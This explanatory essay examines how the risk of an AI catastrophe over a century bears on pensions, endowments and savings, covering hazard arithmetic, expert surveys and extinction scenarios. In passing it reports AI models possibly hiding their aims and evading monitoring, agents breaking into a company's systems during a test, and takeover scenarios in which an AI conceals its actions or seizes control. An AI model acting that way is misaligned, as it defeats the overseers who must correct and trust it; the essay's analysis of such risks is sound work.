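# AI Risk over a Century and Long-Term Financial Planning

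## The question and the terms it needs

Long-term financial planning means giving up the use of money now in return for money, or what it buys, decades later. Planners have to assume that people will still exist then, own things and keep contracts, and they have to assume roughly how rich people will be. Most plans leave these assumptions unstated, but advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes that harder to do because informed people now disagree about all of them. Some researchers expect AI to kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Others expect it to make people far richer than any pension plan allows for, and many economists expect neither. A plan that runs for 40, 80 or 100 years may well still be running when it becomes clear who was right.

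"Transformative AI" means AI that changes living standards, growth or human survival on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people and so could replace all human labour. The forecasts it collects for when such AI will arrive range from 2027 to 2047. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something comparably bad.

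In 2026 the subject spread beyond academia. In November Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said the central bank's staff had begun to model what AI might do to productivity, jobs and investment, as EdexLive reported in *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers*. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put it at around 10%. Both estimates appear in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

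### Who plans, and how far ahead

A worker who starts saving at 25 and retires at 65 waits 40 years before the first withdrawal, and may then live on the money for another 25 or 30. Someone who starts in 2026 would retire in 2066, later than every arrival date that Growiec and Prettner collect.

A pension fund or a life insurer has to look further, because its obligations last as long as its youngest member lives. A 25-year-old who joins a scheme in 2026 could still be drawing a pension in 2091. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) estimates the income and cost of US Social Security, the public scheme that paid benefits to 70 million people in December 2025, over the 75 years from 2026 through 2100. The trustees chose that span because it covers the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone now in the scheme. They also add up income and cost over an "infinite horizon",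 which has no final year. Most of the scheme's income comes from payroll taxes, so its finances depend on people being alive and earning wages, and AI could affect either.

A university endowment usually has no end date. Its managers spend part of the return each year and try to preserve the capital, so for them a century is only a convenient planning horizon. Family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest for states, often plan across generations too. Some borrowers now have similarly long horizons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has sold a 100-year bond.

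The asset manager AllianceBernstein concedes in *The 100-Year Portfolio* (2026) that it is ironic to write about 100-year horizons when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks, may be possible. It answers that such a horizon is mainly a matter of governance, benchmarks and process, since an investor can change the holdings along the way. That is a fair point for an endowment, which can sell its shares if the outlook changes, but an insurer cannot take back an annuity (a promise of income for life) and a government cannot easily remove a dam. Even investors who can change course benefit only if they get some warning of bad news and are still able to act on it.

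Governments plan over long periods when they appraise public works such as railways and flood defences. British officials discount future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year over a project's first 30 years and by lower rates after that. HM Treasury's *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* adds guidance for projects whose effects extend more than 50 years ahead and involve large, effectively irreversible transfers of wealth between generations.

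### Sorting the outcomes by what money is worth

Most lists of AI scenarios sort them by how capable the machines become or how fast the economy grows. For someone deciding about money it is more useful to ask what savings put aside today would be worth to their owner. That gives four outcomes:

- Existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent loss of control or potential from which humanity cannot recover. Savings are worth nothing here, because nobody remains to spend them or because the survivors cannot count on keeping them.
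- Survivable disaster: a severe loss of output, jobs or lives after which people, property and money still exist. Savings that come through it are worth more than usual, because their owners have lost other income.
- Abundance: AI makes goods and services so plentiful, and people share in them so widely, that almost everyone is rich by today's standards. Extra savings are worth little here, because their owner would have lived well without them.
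- Ordinary technical change: AI raises productivity much as electricity and computers did. Savings are worth roughly what planners already expect.

The most important distinction is between catastrophe and disaster. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, points out that economists are used to shocks that end in recovery, as when output rebounds after a fall or a country rebuilds after a war. Leigh represents extinction by multiplying each future year's wellbeing by a survival term, which equals one while humanity survives and zero in every year after it goes extinct. The same multiplication applies to a portfolio. Gold, farmland and government bonds differ considerably in how well they hold their value in a depression, but in extinction they are all worth nothing to their owners, as is any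 insurance policy against extinction.

Savings would be worth nothing after extinction, but giving them zero value after permanent disempowerment is only a rough assumption. Growiec and Prettner count both outcomes as "doom", which is reasonable for comparing humanity's welfare across futures. The difference might matter to a saver, because people who no longer control their civilisation might still buy food and pay rent, and nobody can say whether their old bank balances would still have any value.

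Growiec and Prettner derive their own set of outcomes from four questions, asked in order: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals fit long-run human flourishing, and whether it can correct those goals when circumstances change. If it never arrives, the result is "more of the same". If it arrives without taking over, growth is faster but does not explode. If it takes over with good and correctable goals, the result is "cornucopia", and the remaining branches lead to doom. The scheme has no separate branch for a disaster that people survive, and the economists say they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. The missing branch is a serious gap for a pension fund, because members who survive a disaster will still claim their pensions.

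Mass unemployment counts as a survivable disaster even if the economy is booming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how both could happen at once. If companies can add AI workers faster than they can build factories and infrastructure, capable labour becomes abundant while physical capital stays scarce. Each additional worker then adds less to output, and wages fall. Output could grow by 25% a year or more while ordinary people earn too little to take much part in the economy.

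A milder version comes from three simulations of the US economy that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in 2026. According to *What AI economy looks like?* in Business Today, GDP in 2030 in the most extreme simulation is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and annual growth could eventually reach 15%. But unemployment rises above typical recession levels, and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%, although average wages rise. Anthropic stresses that the simulations are not forecasts, but they show why the sorting has to be done separately for each planner. The same 2030 economy could be close to abundance for someone with a large shareholding and a disaster for a programmer with a mortgage and no savings.

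Abundance therefore requires sharing as well as growth. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year. At 18%, output would increase about fivefold in a decade. Elon Musk has argued that such abundance would make conventional retirement saving unnecessary, but this would be true only for people who received some of the output through wages, ownership or public payments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats "radical shared abundance" as something policy should promote because it is not guaranteed.

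Most existing plans assume ordinary technical change. Wynne and Derr report in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity and computers. They thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make a difference of only a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. They also plotted scenarios for a world without scarcity and for extinction, but saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either. This is a sensible guide to the next few years of growth but a weaker guide to the extremes, because the record since 1870 includes no machines of the kind that would cause them.

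Savers could still lose money in an ordinary future. In one of Warsh's scenarios, AI disappoints after heavy investment, so share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), by an Oxford author, puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and predicts with certainty a crash that will hit retirement savings. No one can justify that certainty, but pension funds and savers have faced falls in share prices before and can prepare for them with familiar tools such as diversification and reserves.

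### Hazard, survival and discounting

An annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The Australian Treasury lecture gives the example of a house fire, which has an annual hazard of about 1 in 300. Insurers can work with that number because houses burn often enough to leave a long record, but there is no such record for human extinction.

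The survival probability is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by a given year. A house with a fire hazard of 1 in 300 each year has about an 87% chance of getting through 40 years without a fire, and about a 72% chance of getting through 100. A risk that looks negligible over one year can therefore matter over the life of an endowment. This arithmetic assumes a constant hazard, which is plausible for houses. The hazard from AI might be highest when the most powerful systems first appear and then fall, or it might keep rising.

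A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner reduces a future benefit to get its value today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, as it stood in February 2026, set a rate of 3.5% for shorter-term proposals. At that rate, £100 of benefit 30 years from now counts as about £36 today. The rate is in real terms, so it applies on top of any allowance for inflation. The choice of rate is a matter of judgement. HM Treasury announced in *Chief Secretary appoints experts to lead review of Green Book discount rate* that the British government has appointed two professors, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to lead an independent review of the rate.

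The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. A deposit that pays 5% while prices rise by 3% earns a real rate of about 2%. Planners sometimes base their discount rate on it, but the two differ because a planner chooses a discount rate, while a market interest rate results from what savers and borrowers agree to.

### What has to be answered

If the chance of an AI catastrophe over a century were zero, planners could ignore that outcome and worry only about growth, jobs and share prices. Wynne and Derr give the extremes little weight rather than none, and over a hundred years that difference could be large.

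If the answer is no, a planner needs a way to handle a probability that may be small and that experts dispute. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner gather range from 0% to almost 100%. An average of these estimates is far less reliable than a fire insurer's figure of 1 in 300, but a plan still has to use some number, since leaving the risk out in effect sets its probability to zero.

The last question is whether any of this should change what people and institutions do with money now. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) grants that saving for retirement would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but argues that this possibility should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. Mint reports in *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* that some people who work on AI safety have stopped paying into retirement accounts, while others save more than before. They disagree partly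 because they assign different probabilities and partly because they have different outcomes in mind. Extinction and abundance are both reasons to spend sooner, while the prospect of losing one's job to a machine is a reason to save more.

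## Why the risk over a century cannot be put at zero

The risk of an AI catastrophe accumulates over the years, as the risk of a house fire does. If the annual hazard h stays constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 1 − h over one year, (1 − h)² over two years, and (1 − h)^100 over a hundred years. The chance of a catastrophe during the century is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^100.

| Annual hazard | Chance within 40 years | Chance within 75 years | Chance within 100 years |
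| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 3.9% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 33% | 53% | 63% |

Multiplying the lowest hazard by the number of years gives nearly the right answer. At 1% a year, the same method would give 100% over a century, which is too high because extinction can happen only once. The hazard in the middle row, 1 in 1,000 a year, is probably the easiest to underrate. No actuary would notice it in a single year's figures, yet it comes to about 7% over the 75 years that the US Social Security trustees project.

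The same formula converts a century figure back into an annual one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over the century is 10% and the risk is spread evenly, the annual hazard is about 0.105%. If all the risk falls in the first 20 years, the hazard is about 0.53% a year until then and zero afterwards. An endowment with a hundred-year horizon faces a 10% risk in both cases. For a 25-year-old who plans to retire at 65, the chance of catastrophe before the first withdrawal is about 4% if the risk is spread evenly and the full 10% if it falls in the first 20 years. A century figure is therefore of little use to a saver without some view of when the risk falls.

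When the hazard itself is uncertain, using its average overstates the risk over a century. A planner might give a 10% chance to a hazard of 1% a year and a 90% chance to a hazard too small to matter. The average hazard is 0.1% a year, which corresponds to 9.5% over a century in the table, but this planner's risk over a century is only about 6.3% (a tenth of 63%). Each year without a catastrophe should also lower the probability of the high hazard, which would fall from 10% to about 4% after a century.

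### Hazards that fade and risks that come once

If the annual risk of extinction stays constant, humanity will eventually die out, however small that risk is. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. The chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero only if the annual risk falls fast enough for the sum of all future annual risks to be finite. This is because, when annual risks are small, the chance of surviving a given period is approximately e raised to the power of minus the sum of the annual risks over that period.

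Suppose the hazard is 1% this year and shrinks by a twentieth every year. The hazards add up to 0.2 even over infinite time, so humanity has about an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Suppose instead that the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These hazards add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the risk is about 5% over the first century and still only about 13% after a million years, while the first path has an 18% risk over the first century. Whether the sum is finite matters to people who think about humanity's distant future. A 100-year plan should consider only the hazards in those 100 years, and over that period the second path is much safer.

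Much of the danger from advanced AI may come from the first arrival of machines that outperform people at everything, a one-time event rather than a hazard that recurs each year. Writers on the subject call a danger that continues for as long as the world stays in some condition a "state risk", and a danger that comes with passing from one condition to another a "transition risk". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the two against each other. Waiting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, exposes the world to background hazards for longer but gives safety research time to lower the risk of the launch. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage fall in launch risk equals the yearly background risk.

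For a pure transition risk, the risk over a century is the chance that the transition happens in that time multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong. If those were 80% and 10%, the risk would be 8%, whether the transition came in 2035 or 2095. Surviving the years before the transition would tell a planner very little about how dangerous it will be, while surviving the transition would mean the risk had passed. But the risk may not be confined to the transition. If people can go on building new systems or misusing old ones, some yearly hazard would remain after a successful transition.

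### A probability that no evidence could change

The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that nobody should assign a probability of exactly zero to anything that is logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule is based on Bayes' theorem, which revises a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the evidence. A probability that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

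A tiny starting probability, unlike zero, can rise with evidence. A planner might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, then find evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The probability would rise to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about a half. A planner who started at zero would still be at zero after both, and could learn nothing from any event short of the catastrophe itself.

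The rule also applies to certainty of doom, and even people with extreme views mostly follow it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, calls any figure a wild guess and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to the same article.

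A planner could, however, satisfy Cromwell's rule with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, which for financial purposes is zero. The planner therefore needs some further reason to think that the probability is large enough to matter.

### Safety arguments can themselves be wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that the report's own reasoning is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that a planner needs is then

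P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In the worked example, a solid-looking report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million, because only the first of these probabilities would fall to zero.

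A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the best ones do, and a seriously flawed paper can go unretracted. They suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. Even the calculations go wrong fairly often. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

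The same method works for AI, although the inputs can only be illustrative. Say someone argues that the risk over the century is 1 in 10,000. A reader gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then has about an 80% chance of being sound. Suppose the reader would put the risk at 1% if the argument were unsound. The overall risk is then about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the original estimate. A 90% chance for the theory is probably too high, since nobody has a tested theory of how machines more capable than people would behave.

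Particle physicists faced this problem earlier, when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning must be far greater than that, even though the physicists had well-tested theories to work from.

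Extra uncertainty usually raises a very low risk estimate. When the starting figure is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative pulls the average up. A middling estimate is as likely to fall as to rise, so the argument makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 10%. It matters for people who claim that the risk is negligible. They can strengthen their case with a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first, because both arguments would then have to fail for their case to fail.

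The formula has its own weakness, which is that it provides no way to estimate P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. Finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that catastrophe is likely, and the method does not determine whether this probability should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A sceptic can keep the total risk very small by choosing a very small value, but then has to defend that value with an argument that might also be mistaken.

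### How little a clean record proves

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, but how reassuring that is depends on the length of the record. If the annual risk of catastrophe is h, the probability of n years in a row without one is (1 − h)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for h gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the annual risk were above 3/n, the chance of n years without a catastrophe would be less than 1 in 20, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound.

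The longer a record without a catastrophe, the lower the upper bound it puts on the annual risk. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, which bounds the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, which gives a bound of nearly 4% a year and so rules out almost nothing over a century. Capable chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, and an exact calculation for a record of about four years gives an upper bound of 53% a year. It would take more than 2,800 years without a catastrophe to lower the bound to 10% a century.

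The 53% figure is an upper bound on the chance that AI ends the world next year, not an estimate of that chance. The calculation shows only that the record is far too short to support a low figure, so a low figure has to rest on something else. Even a longer record would be less reassuring than it looks, because it would come largely from systems weaker than the ones people worry about. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so any record people can consult will show that humanity has survived. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the figure for natural hazards.

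A risk can be worth worrying about even when there are no statistics on it, though some people disagree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, had no large trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to work with contested expert judgements because they must make a decision.

### What Anthropic claims for its own models

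Developers know more about their systems than outsiders do and have commercial reasons to call them safe, yet Anthropic does not claim the risk is absent. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as low.

In August the company had raised that broad estimate from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations became known. Cromwell's rule is meant to allow this kind of revision. Because the company had not put the risk at zero, it could raise its estimate in response to evidence that fell well short of a catastrophe.

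The rating rests on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which combines several fairly modest claims, including that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden, pervasive misalignment in these models, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if it did. Ord and colleagues would approve of using several lines of defence, but these help most when they fail independently. A model skilled enough to hide its aims from its testers might also evade the monitoring meant to catch it. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they may recognise when someone is testing them.

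A planner cannot convert "low" into an annual probability, because Anthropic attaches no number to it. The rating also covers only particular models in 2026, not their successors in 2040 or 2080. The report examines misalignment, automated research and chemical or biological weapons, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this is not an exhaustive list of the dangers. Many people would call an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 low, but if it stayed at that level for a century, the total risk would be 9.5%.

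### The risks of doing without advanced AI

Not building AI would shrink the AI hazard, but the risk over a century would still not be zero because other hazards would remain. No individual saver or pension fund can make that choice, but governments could, and their decision would change the hazards that everyone else has to plan for. RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six global threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade.

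Giving up AI might make some of these hazards worse. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which technological progress creates new dangers but also provides the wealth and tools to defend against them. A world that stopped AI research might have weaker defences against an engineered pathogen, but it might also have fewer people able to make one, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

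Bostrom makes the strongest case against assuming that not building superintelligence is the safe choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without the operation. In the simplest version of the model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

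The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. The break-even risk would fall to 33% if successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, and to 50% if medicine could give them 700 years without superintelligence. The calculation also uses average lifespans, and many people would refuse a gamble with a 97% chance of immediate death whatever the prize.

Bostrom's more detailed models include the option of delaying the launch. People die during a delay, but researchers gain time to make the launch safer. For most of the settings Bostrom tries, the best delay is at most a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow but real progress. Adding a discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the delays, because it reduces the value of the centuries of extra life but leaves the weight given to the danger of dying soon almost unchanged.

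People who favour a much longer delay can reply in two ways. The first is to argue that the risk is higher. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want a worldwide ban, regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and at a risk above 97%, Bostrom's own simple formula would favour never launching. The second is to count future generations. Bostrom considers only people already alive, but said in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he was not defending this stance as the correct one. He showed in 2003 that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction.

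For long-term finance, the deaths that Bostrom counts also differ in kind from extinction, because they leave heirs, pension schemes and an economy behind. Life insurers deal with such deaths every day.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

None of these arguments shows that the risk is large, and there are good reasons to think that human extinction in particular would be difficult to cause. People live in almost every environment on Earth. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and do so before people could learn enough to respond.

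In 2025, three RAND researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

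The team judged that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The researchers were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide alone would not do. Industry can already produce these gases,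 and they last for hundreds or thousands of years, but an AI would have to get them made without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that in every scenario the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help or conceal what it was doing, and keep running after society had collapsed. If each of these conditions had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being met, all four would be met in only 1 in 10,000 cases. That figure is probably too low, because a system capable enough to manage one of the last three would be more likely to manage the others. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

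The study therefore found that extinction would be very hard to achieve but could not rule it out. Vermeer does not think this justifies shutting down AI development, because people value the benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous gases, watching for pandemics and funding safety research. The scenarios show how much would have to go right for a hostile AI to cause extinction, but they do not give a probability, and a more capable system might find methods other than the three considered.

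The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects to the test. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in secure control, an AI could take as long as it needed to do what it liked with the population. The comparison is weak in one respect, since the occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and humanity would have no outside power to rescue it. Still, the criticism of the study's scope is fair, because existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control and the RAND team examined only extinction.

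The study is also less reassuring about a pension fund's prospects than about human survival. A nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a million survivors does not count as extinction, but it would destroy nearly everything a financial plan depends on. Smaller disasters, in which most people survive but the economy shrinks badly, need far less to go wrong than any of RAND's scenarios.

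## What estimates exist for the century, and how far they can be trusted

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so every published probability is a judgement. Some come from single authors, some from surveys of thousands of researchers, and some from forecasters who debated the question with each other. The estimates range from less than 0.5% to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

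### The main estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 1 in 6. He attributed about 10 percentage points of that to AI whose goals conflict with people's, and about 3 points to engineered pandemics. Leigh still relied on the 1 in 6 figure in the Australian Treasury lecture of May 2026, citing both the book and a 2024 work by Ord. Leigh first described it as the chance of human extinction, and later as the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is what Ord estimated. The first description makes extinction seem more likely than Ord claimed.

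The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and had them exchange arguments and update their answers. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and 15 people who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

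The 95% intervals around these medians are wide, running from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. They indicate how far the median might have moved if other people of the same kind had taken part, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

Grace has also led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the October 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues took part. Random subsets of them answered different versions of the extinction question. For the plainest version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 655 answered a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. IFLScience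 mistakenly reported both medians as means. A further 661 estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. On the plain version of the question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

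| Who answered | When | Outcome and horizon | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, coming century | 10% (one person) |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
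| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, next 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control, no time limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, new survey | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 10% |

All of these answers predate 2025, which makes them old for a subject that changes this quickly. The respondents had not seen OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, or senior figures in the industry call for slower AI development. They might well give different numbers today.

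Newer studies mostly deal with outcomes other than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and forecasters and scores their predictions as they come due. In late spring 2026 it asked them to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion survivors, so forecasting it is different from forecasting extinction. The article concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though it calls the odds disturbingly high.

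*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers even smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is low, at roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Even so, these experts give a survivable disaster within five years about the same chance that many AI researchers give an existential catastrophe at any time.

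### How wording and horizon move the answer

The tournament's question covered only extinction, while the surveys also covered permanent disempowerment, which must explain some of the gap between 0.38% and 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from the collapse of civilisation. Someone who thinks collapse is fairly likely but extinction very unlikely could honestly give a high estimate if the question is loosely worded and a tiny one if it strictly means extinction.

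In the 2023 survey, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified loss of control, but 5% when it covered all causes. As a group, the respondents were inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the possible causes and cannot be more probable than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

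The effect is smaller than the doubled median suggests. In the plain-question group, 47% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control group. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few respondents in a hundred answer differently. The plain question's median also doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that researchers became only somewhat more worried.

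The format of the answer also matters. Everyone in the 2023 survey was also asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the plain question. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the figure. Perhaps having to leave room for four other outcomes restrained people who would otherwise have given very high answers.

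Asking for a percentage may also push answers up. Some respondents may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer above zero, whereas asking "1 in how many?" makes 1 in 10,000 as easy to write as 1 in 100. This matters most for people who think the risk is tiny and least for those who put it at 10% or more.

Question wording has had its largest measured effects on forecasts of dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and asked the other half for the probabilities at fixed numbers of years. The first method put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, even though an occupation is a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain this gap, which was still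 56 years in the 2024 survey.

The undated and 100-year questions both produced a median of 5%, which is odd given how strongly wording affects dates. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. No respondent saw both versions, so the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

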